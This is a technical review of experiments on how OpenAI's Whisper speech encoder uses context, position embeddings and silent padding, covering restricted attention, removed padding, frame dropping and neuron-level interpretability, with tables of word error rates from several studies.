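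Without position embeddings, a score called diagonal dominance fell from 0.031 to 0.005. Attention spread across the recording and linked the repeated numbers. So the heads in this layer can match frames by content, but position embeddings normally keep most of their attention on nearby frames.

These figures are averaged over all the heads in one layer, for one recording, and the researchers don't define the score. If it is the average weight that a frame puts on itself, attention spread evenly over 1,500 frames would score 0.0007. The remaining 0.005 would be about seven times that, which the overlap in sound could explain. The encoder also never ran without position embeddings during training, so part of the change may come from the model working badly without them.

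Another result from the same study should make us cautious about treating diagonal attention as a sign of local vectors. The researchers trained a network to reconstruct the original sound from the vectors in the encoder's last layer. On PESQ, a measure of speech quality on which an untouched recording scores about 4.5, the reconstruction scored 1.24 with the normal encoder and 2.95 without position embeddings. The vectors thus kept more detail of the sound when the attention was less diagonal, so a frame can attend mainly to its neighbours and still lose much of what its own 65 ms sounded like.

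### Encoders retrained with local attention

Alastruey and colleagues also retrained their speech translation encoder for Spanish and Italian, with narrow windows in its upper nine layers. BLEU changed by 0.03 and 0.01, as little as it had for German. Across the three languages, the windows ranged from 5 to 25 positions. These positions are coarser than Whisper's frames because two convolutions shorten the input fourfold. With the usual 10 ms spectrogram step, each position represents 40 ms, so the widest window reaches about half a second in each direction.

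However, the first three layers kept full attention, so any position could take in information from the whole recording before the narrow windows began. The final vectors therefore need not be local. For German, 30–35% of the contributions in those three layers fell outside the windows the method suggested, more than in any upper layer. Stacking the nine narrowed layers also widens the total reach, which for German comes to 53 positions on each side, or 2.1 seconds in all.

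A later model, *BrainWhisperer* (Boccato, Olak and Ferrante, 2026), reverses this arrangement, citing EllenaR's finding as a reason to restrict the early layers instead. Boccato, Olak and Ferrante adapted a six-layer Whisper encoder to turn recordings from electrodes in the speech area of the brain into text. They used windowed attention in the first three layers and report that it helped. The signals are not audio, so this does not test how Whisper processes speech. But the two models suggest that after training, an encoder can work with local attention in either its lower or its upper layers, as long as the remaining layers can attend to the whole input.

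Neither team narrowed the window in all layers at once. EllenaR did, and without any retraining.

### Narrowing every window in tiny

EllenaR allowed each frame in tiny's encoder to attend only to the k nearest frames on either side. The test clip comes from *Hot Ones*, an interview show whose guests eat spicy chicken wings. The table separates the remaining parts of the original sentence from text that appeared only under a narrower window.

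| k | Window each way | New text | What is left of the original sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Whole clip | None | "hot ones. The show where celebrities answer hot questions while feeding even hotter wings." |
| 100 | 2.0 s | "I am Shana Evans. I'm Join Today." | "Hot ones. The show where celebrities answer hot questions, what feeding, eating hot wings." |
| 75 | 1.5 s | "Hi, I'm Shannon, and I'm joined today." | "The show with celebrities and their hot questions, what feeding, eating hot wings." |
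| 50 | 1.0 s | None | "The show where celebrities enter hot questions, what leading, what leading, what are we." |
| 20 | 0.4 s | "I'm joined today" | Nothing |
| 10 | 0.2 s | None | Nothing |

If we take the unrestricted transcript as the reference and ignore the new text, the sentence has 3 errors in 14 words at k = 100 (21%), 8 at k = 75 (57%) and 10 at k = 50 (71%). EllenaR describes the transcript at k = 75 as reasonably accurate, which is generous, and concludes that the encoder stores information locally.

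The new text may still reflect real speech. The host of *Hot Ones* is Sean Evans, and "Shana Evans" and "Shannon" look like versions of his name. He may introduce himself in the clip, in which case the narrower window recovered speech that the unrestricted model missed. Tiny may also have learned from other recordings that an introduction tends to follow this sentence, in which case the new text is a hallucination and its seven extra words raise the error rate at k = 75 to 107%. EllenaR gives no reference transcript, so we can't calculate a true WER, and this is only one clip.

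Narrowing the window makes whole stretches of the transcript disappear. "Hot ones" is gone at k = 75, and at k = 20 only a phrase from the very end remains. If a narrow window only blurred the individual sounds, we would expect wrong words throughout. The decoder may be failing to locate the start of the speech or the part to transcribe next. One clip can't settle whether this happens, but the possibility means a poor transcript isn't proof that the vectors no longer represent the sounds.

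Because the model was not retrained, the window looks more harmful than it needs to be. If a long-range head normally puts 5% of its weight inside the window and 95% outside, masking the outside frames increases the inside weights twentyfold so that they still sum to 1. The frame loses the distant information and also receives far more nearby information than this head normally provides. Later layers were not trained on such input. EllenaR's results mix these two kinds of damage. Separating them would require retraining, or a mask that removes distant frames without boosting the others.

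### How the windows add up

The windows add up over the layers, so each frame is less restricted than k suggests. In tiny's four layers, k = 75 lets information travel

4 × 75 = 300 frames = 6 seconds

in each direction. Deeper encoders allow much more:

| k | One layer | tiny (4 layers) | small (12) | large (32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 s | 0.8 s | 2.4 s | 6.4 s |
| 20 | 0.4 s | 1.6 s | 4.8 s | 12.8 s |
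| 50 | 1.0 s | 4.0 s | 12.0 s | Whole clip |
| 75 | 1.5 s | 6.0 s | 18.0 s | Whole clip |
| 100 | 2.0 s | 8.0 s | 24.0 s | Whole clip |

According to EllenaR, the words "hot questions" fall between 3.0 and 3.5 seconds in the *Hot Ones* clip, so the whole sentence probably lasts about five seconds. At k = 75, each frame in the sentence could still draw on all of the sentence, so even a perfect transcript would not have shown that a frame depends only on audio within 1.5 seconds. In the large model, k = 75 doesn't limit the total distance information can travel through the layers. To keep each frame's context within about a second either way, k would have to be 1.

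The sums also make the failures at small k harder to interpret. HuBERT needed about two seconds of audio on either side of a frame. With k = 50, tiny's frames could draw on four seconds either way, yet tiny failed to transcribe the second half of the sentence correctly. Perhaps its encoder needs more context than HuBERT's. But a model that has learned to fetch distant information directly, through a long-range head, did not need to learn to pass it from frame to frame, and may be unable to do so when the mask blocks the direct route. At k = 50, tiny probably used somewhere between one second of context on either side, the limit for a single layer, and four seconds, the limit for all the layers together.

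A narrow window can also cut padding frames off from the speech. In EllenaR's map, every padding frame attends to the end of the speech, which can be up to 1,000 frames away if the speech ends at frame 500. With k = 100, four layers can carry information only 400 frames, so the frames after 900 receive nothing from the speech. With k = 50 the limit is frame 700, and with k = 10 it is frame 540. All the windows that EllenaR tried cut off more than half of the padding in such a clip. If the decoder relies on the padding frames to stop at the right point or to locate the speech, the transcript could fail even though the speech frames have all the context they need. Narrowing the window for the speech frames alone would test this.

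### Dividing the encoder into blocks

In *WhisperKit*, Durmus, Okan and colleagues (2025) restricted attention in the much larger large-v3-turbo encoder and retrained it. They wanted live transcription on Apple devices. Full attention is wasteful for this because each new second of audio changes the input for all 1,500 frames, so the encoder has to process the full 30 seconds again. An encoder that handles each 15-second block separately can compute the vectors for a block of silence once and reuse them. On a laptop, this cut the encoder's running time from 612 to 218 milliseconds.

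The encoder was retrained on Common Voice recordings by self-distillation, in which a model learns to reproduce the outputs of its original version. The table gives the word error rate (WER) on LibriSpeech, a set of audiobook recordings, and on the earnings calls in Earnings-22.

| What each frame can attend to | LibriSpeech WER | Earnings-22 WER |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 seconds (original model) | 1.93% | 11.55% |
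| Its own 15-second block | 2.25% | 12.85% |
| Its own 10-second block | 3.39% | 13.86% |
| Its own 5-second block | 25.58% | 39.75% |
| Its own 5-second block and all earlier ones | 2.32% | 12.89% |

Limiting the encoder's attention to 15-second blocks raises the error rate very little, and 10-second blocks raise it slightly more, but with 5-second blocks the error rate on LibriSpeech is 13 times the original. Letting the 5-second blocks attend to earlier ones removes almost all of that increase.

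The small differences may not be due to the masks, because retraining changes accuracy by itself and the table has no model retrained the same way with full attention. After retraining on five languages, the version with 15-second blocks was better than the original in French and German, and about two points worse in Chinese. A difference of 0.3 points in English could come from either the mask or the training data. Retraining alone is very unlikely to explain a jump to 25.58%, since the other three versions were also retrained and had no large loss of accuracy.

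The collapse at 5 seconds is consistent with the evidence that a few seconds of context are enough, because a block restricts attention much more than a sliding window does. Under a sliding window, frame 250 can attend to frame 251, and information can move further with every layer. With 5-second blocks, frame 250 is the last of one block and frame 251 is the first of the next. The block edges are in the same place in all 32 layers, so attention cannot carry information across them. The two frames share only the 45 ms of audio that overlaps before the first layer.

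In the same 32-layer encoder, a sliding window of ten frames each way could carry information 6.4 seconds in both directions, further than the length of a 5-second block. Context within a block also depends on a frame's position. A frame in the middle has 2.5 seconds on each side, while frame 251, the first in the second block, has five seconds after it and nothing before it. In 5-second blocks, 40% of frames have less than a second of context on one side, compared with 13% in 15-second blocks. The result therefore doesn't show that Whisper needs more than five seconds of context around each frame, because many frames had nowhere near that much on both sides.

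### Why the 5-second blocks might fail

Durmus and colleagues don't explain the collapse. Three plausible causes are words cut in two at the edges, missing earlier context, and lost information about where the speech ends. No one has tested these directly, but judging by the figures, some are more likely than others.

There are too few edges between blocks for cut words to account for all the added errors. Krichli, Raj and Keshet (2025), in *CarelessWhisper*, a version of Whisper for live speech, do name cut words as one of two main obstacles to processing audio in chunks, along with a lack of context for words that sound alike. But six blocks have only five edges between them, and at the French recordings' average of 369 ms per word, 30 seconds of unbroken speech contains about 81 words. Five cut words would add about 6 points to the WER. If each edge also spoiled the word before and the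 word after, the increase would be about 19 points, still less than the 23.65 on LibriSpeech or 28.20 on Earnings-22.

The damage also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of edges. Earnings calls last much longer than 30 seconds, so speech should fill most of the input and cross most of the edges. On Earnings-22, the WER rose by 1.30 points with one edge (15-second blocks) and by 2.31 with two (10-second blocks). At that rate, five edges would add about 6 points, which matches the estimate from word length, but the actual increase is nearly five times as large. A cut word can cause more than one error, since Krichli and colleagues observed that audio ending in the middle of a word can set off repetition or hallucination, but we would expect the same at the edges of the longer blocks. Cut words therefore probably explain a minor part of the collapse.

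The separate blocks' errors seem to come mostly from missing past audio rather than missing future audio. Giving each block access to earlier blocks lowered the WER on LibriSpeech from 25.58% to 2.32%, even though the last frame of each block still had no access to the audio after it.

Other models for live speech support this. In *Adapting Whisper for Streaming Speech Recognition via Two-Pass Decoding*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Whisper medium on 5,800 hours of earnings calls to process audio in short chunks while keeping earlier audio available, and added a second decoder that writes text as the audio arrives. The WER on their own test calls was 16.65% with 1.5-second chunks, 17.30% with 1 second, 18.35% with half a second and 25.54% with a tenth of a second. When earlier audio remains available, accuracy therefore falls gradually rather than collapsing, even with chunks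 far shorter than 5 seconds. Some of the extra errors were only formatting differences, such as "1.3 million dollars" instead of "$1.3 million", because the model had to output the number before the word "dollars" arrived.

Future audio does matter at short range. Durmus and colleagues also tried a mask that let each frame attend only to earlier frames, but rejected it because accuracy dropped. Krichli and colleagues prove that withholding later audio from an unmodified encoder changes the vectors of earlier frames. This is expected, since softmax gives every frame at least a little weight, and the theorem doesn't establish how large the change is. Figures from Zhou and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit of future audio comes from roughly the first half-second, at least in a model trained to work with little future audio.

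But a block that can attend to earlier ones gains several kinds of history at once: the first half of a word split across blocks, the preceding words, a longer sample of the speaker's voice, and a way to tell whether any speech came before. We therefore can't tell from the comparison which one mattered.

History also can't be essential in every design. The *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that takes in text, images, audio and video. Its audio encoder started from Whisper large-v3, and its developers then replaced full attention with attention within separate 2-second blocks. According to Qwen's model card, the 3-billion-parameter version has a WER of 2.2% on the same LibriSpeech test, against 1.8% for Whisper large-v3. In Sandhu, Ndubuaku and colleagues' *TACE*, a different recogniser ran on 2-second chunks after light retraining, and its WER stayed within 5 points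 of the original. A 5-point increase would be large for a good recogniser, but much smaller than the 24 or 28 points that Durmus and colleagues lost with longer blocks.

Qwen's model had far more training after the change, and in place of Whisper's small decoder it had a large language model, which its developers intended to handle the longer context. So Whisper's encoder can probably learn to work without history if the decoder learns to combine the pieces. Turbo's decoder has only four layers and was originally trained on vectors from an encoder with full attention. The 5-second encoder may be producing usable vectors that this decoder can't combine. If so, more training might fix much of the problem without changing the mask.

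The recordings used for retraining could matter too. Common Voice consists mostly of single sentences that last a few seconds, many of which would fit into one or two 5-second blocks, so the encoder would have had little training on speech that continues over several blocks. This can't be the whole explanation, because the encoder with 10-second blocks had even less of this training and still did well on long calls.

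The remaining possible explanation is that the model loses information about where the speech ends. With 5-second blocks, a seven-second sentence leaves four blocks of pure silence, which have no access to the speech. If large-v3-turbo uses its padding as tiny seems to, those blocks can no longer record that someone was speaking and then stopped. Two results count against this as the main cause. The 15-second blocks also isolate a silent block whenever a clip is shorter than 15 seconds, yet their WER on LibriSpeech was only 2.25%. The collapse was also worse on Earnings-22, where there should be little padding. The lost information may add errors on short clips, but it can hardly explain 28 points on long calls.

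Some newer speech encoders are trained with restricted attention from the start. The audio encoder in the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) was trained on 20 million hours of audio with attention windows of 1 to 8 seconds. *Voxtral Realtime* (2026) uses a sliding window that lets each frame attend to the previous 15 seconds and to no later frames. These windows are many times wider than the ten frames that sufficed for most of tiny's heads. Both encoders were trained separately from Whisper, so they are evidence of what works in speech recognition but not of how Whisper itself behaves.

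The positions of the errors would help to separate the possible causes in Whisper. If the errors came from words cut at block boundaries, they would cluster around 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 seconds. Missing history would cause the most errors in the first second or two of each block and fewer towards its end. A decoder that could no longer detect where the speech ended would add words after the last real one, or stop too early. Durmus and colleagues report only the total WER, which can't distinguish between these causes.

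## Cutting and shifting the input audio

If Whisper relies on silent padding to detect where speech ends, removing the padding should make it add text after the last real word. Several teams have removed it, mostly to save computation, and found extra text. Their results also show that Whisper still recognises most of the words without the padding.

### Encoding five seconds as 250 frames

Whisper's standard code turns a five-second clip into 250 frames of speech and 1,250 frames of silence. The network's convolutions and self-attention work on any number of frames, so a program can compute 500 spectrogram frames instead of 3,000 and send only the 250 speech frames into the first transformer layer.

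For those 250 frames, removing the padding has nearly the same effect as hiding it with an attention mask. In both cases, the attention weights on the speech frames rise to make up for the missing weights on the padding. The encoder's input differs only at the cut, where the convolutions no longer reach into the silence. But the decoder still receives 1,500 vectors when the encoder uses a mask, and only 250 when the padding is removed.

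The programmer also has to choose which 250 of the 1,500 position embeddings to add. These frames would get the first 250 in the padded clip. Using the last 250 instead places the speech at the end of the window, between seconds 25 and 30.

Jeffries and colleagues tested both choices on tiny.en before they built Moonshine. They used the 2,611 recordings in LibriSpeech's test-clean set that fit into 30 seconds, and decoded with a beam size of 5. Beam search keeps several candidate transcripts instead of always taking the most likely next token, which usually reduces repetition.

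| Input | Silence after the speech | Position of the last frame | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padded to 30 seconds | Yes | 1,500 | 5.21% |
| Unpadded, first positions | No | Varies (250 for five seconds) | 107.38% |
| Unpadded, last positions | No | 1,500 | 18.45% |

### How the error rate passes 100%

A WER above 100% means that the transcripts contain inserted words. With the first positions, Jeffries and colleagues saw many repetitions towards the end of the transcripts, even when they used beam search.

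A few such transcripts can dominate the average. Suppose Whisper transcribes a 20-word sentence perfectly and then writes a five-word phrase 20 times. The 100 inserted words give that clip a WER of 500%. If one clip in five ends this way and the rest are transcribed perfectly, the WER for the whole set is 100%, although Whisper recognised every spoken word. A WER of 107% therefore doesn't measure how well the encoder represented the speech.

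The two unpadded versions contain the same sound, so the difference between 107.38% and 18.45% comes from their position embeddings. In training, every input ended at position 1,500. Some inputs had speech up to that point, since OpenAI cut long recordings into 30-second segments, and others had silence after the speech. Whisper could therefore have learned to treat either a long silence or speech that reaches the last position as a sign that there is nothing left to transcribe. An unpadded clip with the last positions still has the second sign. The same clip with the first positions has neither, because its speech stops at position 250 with no silence after it, which never occurred in training.

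This explanation fits the numbers, but the test doesn't prove it. Using the last positions makes the speech begin at second 25 with nothing before it, which is also unusual and may account for some of the remaining 13 points of added error. Jeffries and colleagues don't report substitutions, deletions and insertions separately, so we can't tell whether those points come from extra text or from misheard words.

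### Are the spoken words still correct?

In *NPUsper* (2026), Lee, Lee and colleagues separated hallucinations from recognition errors. They wanted to run Whisper on phones without padding, and tested it on 200 LibriSpeech clips of about nine seconds each. The error rate was clearly higher without padding, but when they deleted the text that continued past the end of the reference transcript, WER and character error rate came close to those with full padding. They concluded that padding mainly prevents hallucination and does little to help Whisper recognise speech.

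This is the best evidence so far that Whisper's speech frames don't depend much on the silence after them. The deletion favours the unpadded version because it uses the correct transcript to decide what to remove. A live system has no such transcript, so the same step would be harder there. Lee and colleagues instead detect the extra tokens from the decoder's cross-attention. But deleting text at the end can't correct a misheard word in the middle, and many such errors would have remained if the encoder needed the padding to represent speech.

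In a separate set of 250 LibriSpeech clips, Whisper base hallucinated on 34.4% without padding and on none with it. Without padding, small hallucinated on 24.0% and medium on 36.4%, so larger models don't reliably hallucinate less. These rates also fit the arithmetic above, in which a minority of clips with long repetitions produces a very high average.

The padding can still affect words within the speech. *Whisper ACFT*, a model page by litert-community, gives transcripts of one 2.9-second sentence with windows of 5, 10 and 30 seconds. The speech has the same position embeddings in each window, so only the amount of silence after it changes. The models are compressed versions of Whisper, fine-tuned for short windows.

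| Model | 5-second window | 10-second window | 30-second window |
|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | "in Seoul" | "and soil" | "and soul" |
| base | "and soul" | "and soul" | "in Seoul" |
| small | "in Seoul" | "in Seoul" | "in Seoul" |

The speaker says "The current weather in Seoul is cloudy." With the tiny and base models, silence after the sentence changes the transcription of a word in the middle. More silence improves base's transcription and worsens tiny's, which suggests that the alternatives were almost equally likely, so a small change was enough to alter the output. The example shows that the transcription of a word can depend on the padding even when Whisper stops at the right place, but it is only one sentence, and the change could arise in the encoder or the decoder.

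Lee and colleagues found that padding can change the output through the decoder alone. Their phone software accepts only a few fixed input lengths, so it still adds a little padding, which they normally mask from the decoder's cross-attention. For one sentence, they removed this mask while keeping the encoder's input the same, so the speech frames did not change. The most likely tokens began to differ after the tenth step. At the next step, the token that the decoder would otherwise have chosen was no longer among the three most likely.

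### Fine-tuning Whisper for shorter inputs

Whisper.cpp, a version of Whisper for ordinary computers and phones, has a setting called audio_ctx that shortens the encoder's input. According to litert-community, it keeps the first N position embeddings, the choice that gave Jeffries and colleagues a word error rate of 107%. Whisper.cpp's *stream : add "audio_ctx" parameter*, which introduced the setting, says that using 512 frames, about ten seconds, makes the encoder roughly three times faster but lowers transcript quality.

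FUTO, which makes a voice-typing app for Android, tried to remove this loss by fine-tuning. FUTO's *Finetuning Whisper for dynamic audio context robustness* (2024) describes the method. It starts with two copies of a Whisper model. One stays fixed and processes the padded clip. The other processes a shortened input matched to the length of the clip, and training adjusts it until its internal vectors resemble those of the fixed copy. FUTO then measured WER on the first 128 recordings of each test set:

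| Test set and model | Original, 30 s | Original, shortened | Fine-tuned, 30 s | Fine-tuned, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech clean, tiny.en | 4.73% | 225.99% | 4.96% | 5.50% |
| LibriSpeech other, tiny.en | 16.17% | 590.61% | 17.57% | 16.51% |
| LibriSpeech clean, small.en | 2.77% | 79.7% | 2.88% | 2.81% |
| VoxPopuli German, base | 22.47% | 318.15% | 23.93% | 22.31% |

Fine-tuning removes almost all the damage. Without it, the word error rate on LibriSpeech's harder set ("other") is 590.61%. At least 490 of those points must be insertions, since substitutions and deletions can't exceed 100, and FUTO attributes the extreme values to repetition. Because the fine-tuning data were all in English, the German result suggests that the model learned a general way to handle short inputs rather than better recognition of particular words.

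These results show that Whisper's design doesn't require padding, but they are weaker evidence about the original encoder. Fine-tuning could have changed how the encoder represents speech, how the decoder recognises the end, or both. FUTO doesn't specify whether the vectors it matched came from the encoder, the decoder or both. Jeffries and colleagues had less success fine-tuning Whisper for variable lengths on public datasets, and couldn't beat the original's accuracy. They then trained Moonshine from scratch without padding, and its tiny version averaged a WER of 12.66% over eight test sets, against 12.81% for tiny.en.

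### How much silence is enough?

Some of the padding may be enough. In *Variable audio_ctx consistently produces ~3x speedup for short audio clips* (2024), dscripka, a whisper.cpp user, tested this on 200 Common Voice clips with an average length of about 5.7 seconds. The rule was to keep

N = (clip length in seconds / 30) × 1500 + 128 frames.

For a clip of average length, that is 285 + 128 = 413 frames, so about 2.6 seconds of silence follow the recording.

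| Frames kept | base.en WER | base.en total time | tiny.en WER | tiny.en total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 20.06% | 204 s | 25.81% | 121 s |
| Clip length + 128 | 19.2% | 60 s | 25.83% | 40 s |
| 256 | 43.03% | 205 s | 38.73% | 81 s |

With 128 extra frames, accuracy stayed about the same. Whisper still stopped properly even though the input ended near position 413, so at least for these clips, it doesn't need silence all the way to position 1,500.

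The 256-frame setting covers only 5.12 seconds, so many clips lost some of their speech as well as the silence. Whisper also seems to have written extra text, because base.en took more than three times as long as with 413 frames even though the encoder had less work. The additional time must have gone into decoding.

Wang, Xu and Lin (2025), in *WhisperFlow*, found that shortening the padding raised Whisper's word error rate (WER) on LibriSpeech, and that one second of padding was worse than none. The WER was 4.8% with padding to 30 seconds, 8.3% with five seconds of padding, 9.7% with none and 11.1% with one second. In their example, Whisper transcribes "who uttered them" correctly every time, but then adds "A new adventure" without padding, "The" with one second, and "The poor wretch! The poor" with five.

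These additions look like the start of another sentence. A short silence doesn't help, perhaps because a one-second pause in ordinary recordings usually comes before more speech. If so, the decoder needs a silence too long to be a pause, or some other sign that the speech has ended.

But this doesn't explain why 2.6 seconds of silence was enough for dscripka when five seconds wasn't enough for Wang and colleagues. The recordings may be part of the reason. Common Voice volunteers start and stop their own recordings, so many clips probably already end with some silence. In another comparison, the benefit of short padding also varied between datasets. The models and decoding settings may also have differed. No fixed amount of silence seems to work for every recording.

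Wang and colleagues therefore trained a half-second sound (25 frames), which they call a hush word, to replace it. The hush word starts as 8,000 random audio samples, which they append to a recording before running Whisper. With Whisper's weights frozen, training adjusts these samples to make the correct transcript followed by the end token as likely as possible. Training on many recordings produces a single hush word that works for one Whisper model. Longer hush words fitted the training data better but caused new hallucinations on short clips.

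With the hush word, inputs averaged about ten seconds and the encoder needed a third of the computation, without a large loss of accuracy. On LibriSpeech and on recordings of TED talks, five seconds of silence or white noise gave error rates 1–3 points higher than with the hush word and required about 40% more computation. On FLEURS, a collection of short read sentences, two seconds of white noise worked about as well as the hush word.

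So 25 frames can largely replace more than a thousand silent ones. A sound optimised for this purpose may not resemble the cue that Whisper normally uses to detect the end, so it doesn't show what that cue is. But its effect is evidence that unpadded speech frames contain most of what the decoder needs.

The hush word is based on an attack called Muting Whisper, in which the attacker puts a trained 0.64-second sound before the speech. The decoder then outputs the end token immediately, so the transcript is empty even though the speech is unchanged. A sound in the first second can therefore cause words to be missing at second 20. The empty transcript doesn't show whether this happens in the encoder or the decoder.

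Live systems that use very short inputs lose some accuracy even when they catch the hallucinations. On TED talks, Lee and colleagues' system had a WER of 14.18%, compared with 11.26% and 11.40% for two systems that use 30-second windows. Its inputs averaged about 3.7 seconds in one set of tests. Inputs that short leave out silence and earlier speech, and can cut words in two, so the difference of about three points doesn't measure the effect of padding alone.

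### Dropping frames throughout the clip

Removing the padding cuts frames from the end. Cho and colleagues instead kept only every k-th frame, without retraining Whisper. They dropped the other frames either before the encoder layers, so that the encoder never processed them, or after, so that the encoder processed every frame but the decoder read only every k-th output vector. The table shows the WER on LibriTTS, a set of clean audiobook recordings.

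| Model | All frames | Before, k = 2 | Before, k = 3 | Before, k = 4 | After, k = 2 | After, k = 3 | After, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 8.86% | 21.23% | 171.1% | 253.8% | 9.42% | 11.50% | 16.57% |
| base | 6.87% | 12.47% | 73.12% | 190.3% | 6.76% | 7.11% | 8.22% |
| small | 5.02% | 8.04% | 40.04% | 112.3% | 5.13% | 5.54% | 6.35% |
| medium | 4.61% | 6.22% | 19.51% | 73.16% | 4.70% | 4.94% | 5.54% |
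| large | 4.31% | 4.63% | 16.20% | 72.34% | 4.30% | 4.69% | 5.47% |

Keeping only every fourth frame of the encoder's output raises the large model's WER by just 1.2 points. The information about a word must therefore be spread over several frames, so that a regular sample of them is enough. If the encoder gathered each word into a single frame, for example the last one, dropping three-quarters of the frames would make most words unrecognisable.

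Some of this may come from the 65 ms of audio that each frame covers before the encoder layers. With k = 4, the remaining frames are 80 ms apart, so neither covers the 15 ms between them. Cho and colleagues argue that the encoder has moved information from the dropped frames into their neighbours. That is likely, but 15 ms is shorter than most speech sounds, and the decoder can also fill small gaps using learned patterns in text.

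Raising k to 6 widens the gaps, with frames 120 ms apart and 55 ms of each interval uncovered. WER rises to 20.82% for small, 47.60% for base and 70.26% for tiny. Words in the French recordings average 369 ms, so the decoder would still have about three vectors per word, which is often not enough for these models to represent a whole word. The encoder seems to spread information over short distances without condensing a word into every frame it occupies.

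Dropping frames before the encoder does much more harm. Cho and colleagues say that k = 2 preserves the original accuracy, which is roughly true for the large model, but the tiny model's WER more than doubles. They attribute the jump in WER at k = 3 to the loss of overlap, since the remaining frames are 60 ms apart and share only 5 ms of sound.

Missing sound can hardly be the whole reason, because at k = 3 some frame still covers every moment of the clip. Dropping frames also changes the timing. The researchers drop them before adding the position embeddings, so the remaining frames presumably get consecutive positions. A word that took 18 frames now takes six, as if the speaker were talking three times as fast. One could separate the two effects by dropping the same frames but keeping the original position embeddings for the rest.

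For large at k = 2 with consecutive positions, the input stops at position 750 but still includes the silence after the speech, and WER rises by only 0.3 points. Together with dscripka's test, this suggests that an input can end well before position 1,500 without triggering repetition, provided enough silence follows the speech.

Noise makes the difference between the two methods clearer. Cho and colleagues added white noise to 200 clips until it was as strong as the speech. Large-v3's WER was 15.34% with all frames, 16.19% with every second frame dropped after the encoder, and 39.91% with every second frame dropped before it. The encoder thus makes good use of neighbouring frames when the sound is poor, and by its last layer it has already combined much of their information.

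Dropping frames in both places leaves 375 of the 1,500 vectors. The added errors are mostly missing or wrong articles and plural endings, which are short and quiet. In three language models that use Whisper's encoder, the same reduction particularly hurt performance on questions about timing. On average, the models got wrong 20.4% of the intonation questions and 20.3% of the pause questions that they had previously answered correctly. Neighbouring frames are more interchangeable for identifying words than for judging exact timing.

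In *Early Attentive Sparsification Accelerates Neural Speech Transcription*, Xu, Sharify and colleagues (2025) selected frames by how much attention they receive instead of dropping them at regular intervals. They searched for the best layer at which to drop frames and the best share to drop. The best versions removed 40–60% of the frames at an early encoder layer and ran up to 1.6 times faster, with less than 1% loss of accuracy and no fine-tuning.

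By that stage, each frame already has its position embedding, so the remaining speech keeps its original timing. This may be why dropping so many frames did so little harm. But a short clip can consist mostly of padding, so a method that drops 60% of all frames might remove little speech. The share of speech frames removed would better measure how much of the input can be dropped without harm.

### Moving the same speech within the window

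None of these experiments isolates the effect of position. Jeffries and colleagues came closest by comparing the first and last positions, but both versions lack padding, and they compared transcripts rather than encoder vectors. A shift test would place the same recording at different points in a full 30-second window and compare the vectors for the same sound.

A four-second clip normally fills frames 1 to 200. If ten seconds of digital silence are added before it and 16 seconds after it, the speech fills frames 501 to 700, and frame 600 contains the sound that was in frame 100. The shift should be a multiple of 320 samples, the distance between frames. Otherwise the frames would fall on slightly different parts of each sound, and the vectors could change for that reason alone. Ten seconds is 160,000 samples, or exactly 500 frames.

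The two vectors will differ even if the encoder represents the speech in the same way, because the position embeddings pass along the residual stream. To correct for this, let m(p) be the average final-layer vector at position p over many unrelated recordings that fill the whole window. For a shift of s frames, the remaining difference is

Δ(t, s) = ‖ [h(t) − m(t)] − [h′(t + s) − m(t + s)] ‖,

where h and h′ are the vectors before and after the shift. Taken alone, the size of Δ means little. The control is the same calculation for two different pieces of speech at the same two positions. If Δ is much smaller for the same speech than for different speech, the vectors mostly describe the sound, wherever it occurs.

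Moving the speech to second 10 changes its position embeddings, but it also puts 500 silent frames before it and removes 500 from after it. A second control should separate these changes, for example by giving the speech position embeddings 501 to 700 and leaving out the silent frames before it. Any difference from the full shifted version would then come from the silence before the speech, apart from small effects at the cut. Running the decoder on both versions would show whether a change in the vectors also changes the words.

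We can also check the code by moving every frame, including the padding, by 500 places along with its position embedding. The encoder layers get information about order only from the position embeddings, so the encoder should produce the same vectors in a new order. If the vectors change by more than tiny rounding differences, the code has a bug.

A small Δ would not prove that each frame depends only on nearby audio, because a frame that depends on all four seconds of the sentence can keep the same vector when the whole sentence moves. One could test for this by keeping the audio at and around frame 600 in place and changing the speech further away.

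## How long individual features stay active

A frame's vector represents many things at once, which may depend on different stretches of audio. One part of the vector might mark an "s" based on a tenth of a second of sound, while another marks the language based on the whole sentence. Several researchers have therefore examined features one at a time, mostly by listening to the audio at the moments when each is most active.

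### From a peak to a sound

A feature has one value per frame, so each clip gives a curve of 1,500 values. If the curve peaks at frame 60, the researcher plays the audio around 1.2 seconds. After doing this for thousands of clips, the researcher compares the ones with the highest peaks. If they all have an "m" at the peak, the feature gets the label "m".

The same curve gives the feature's duration, which is the number of consecutive frames around the peak in which the value stays above some threshold, multiplied by 20 ms. Even an instantaneous click can appear in three or four frames, because neighbouring frames overlap. A feature that responds to any trace of the click would therefore be active for 60–80 ms even if it received no information from other frames.

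### Neurons in Whisper tiny

EllenaR ran 10,000 two-second clips through Whisper tiny and looked for peaks in the neurons of its feed-forward networks, which have 1,536 neurons each. EllenaR published labels for 40 of the first 50 neurons in the third of the four encoder layers. Thirty-seven of them peak on speech sounds such as "m", "w" or "th", and three peak on noise or a microphone turning on.

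A few of the labels, such as "the" and "air", are longer than a single speech sound. In the fourth layer, EllenaR found one neuron for "said" and another for "way" or "wait". If the "said" neuron responds to the whole word rather than to one of its sounds, it must use information from other frames, since the word lasts much longer than 65 ms.

EllenaR found no recognisable sounds in the first two layers and guessed that the neurons there respond to frequency patterns that people don't hear as distinct sounds.

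Some neurons respond to different sounds at different strengths. Neuron 1 in the third layer responds to "sh", "ch" and "j", and neuron 3 to a hard "c" and "g". A label based on a neuron's highest peaks therefore covers only some of the sounds it responds to. Lowering the threshold lengthens each peak and also adds frames with other sounds to the count of active frames.

Negative values can also distort the count, because counting every nonzero frame includes the small dips around a positive peak and makes the neuron seem active for longer than it is. The dips come from GELU, the function that produces the neuron's output. GELU is close to zero for strongly negative inputs, falls to about −0.17 at an input of −0.75, and then rises. If a neuron's input climbs smoothly from strongly negative to positive and back, its output must pass through the dip on both sides of the peak. Sadov (2024),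 in *Feature Discovery in Audio Models*, confirmed the labels and noticed that neuron 1's positive peaks often have small negative values on either side. Sadov took this as evidence that the neuron represents sounds in a nonlinear way, but GELU is a simpler explanation, since these values, between −0.17 and −0.15, are at the bottom of its dip.

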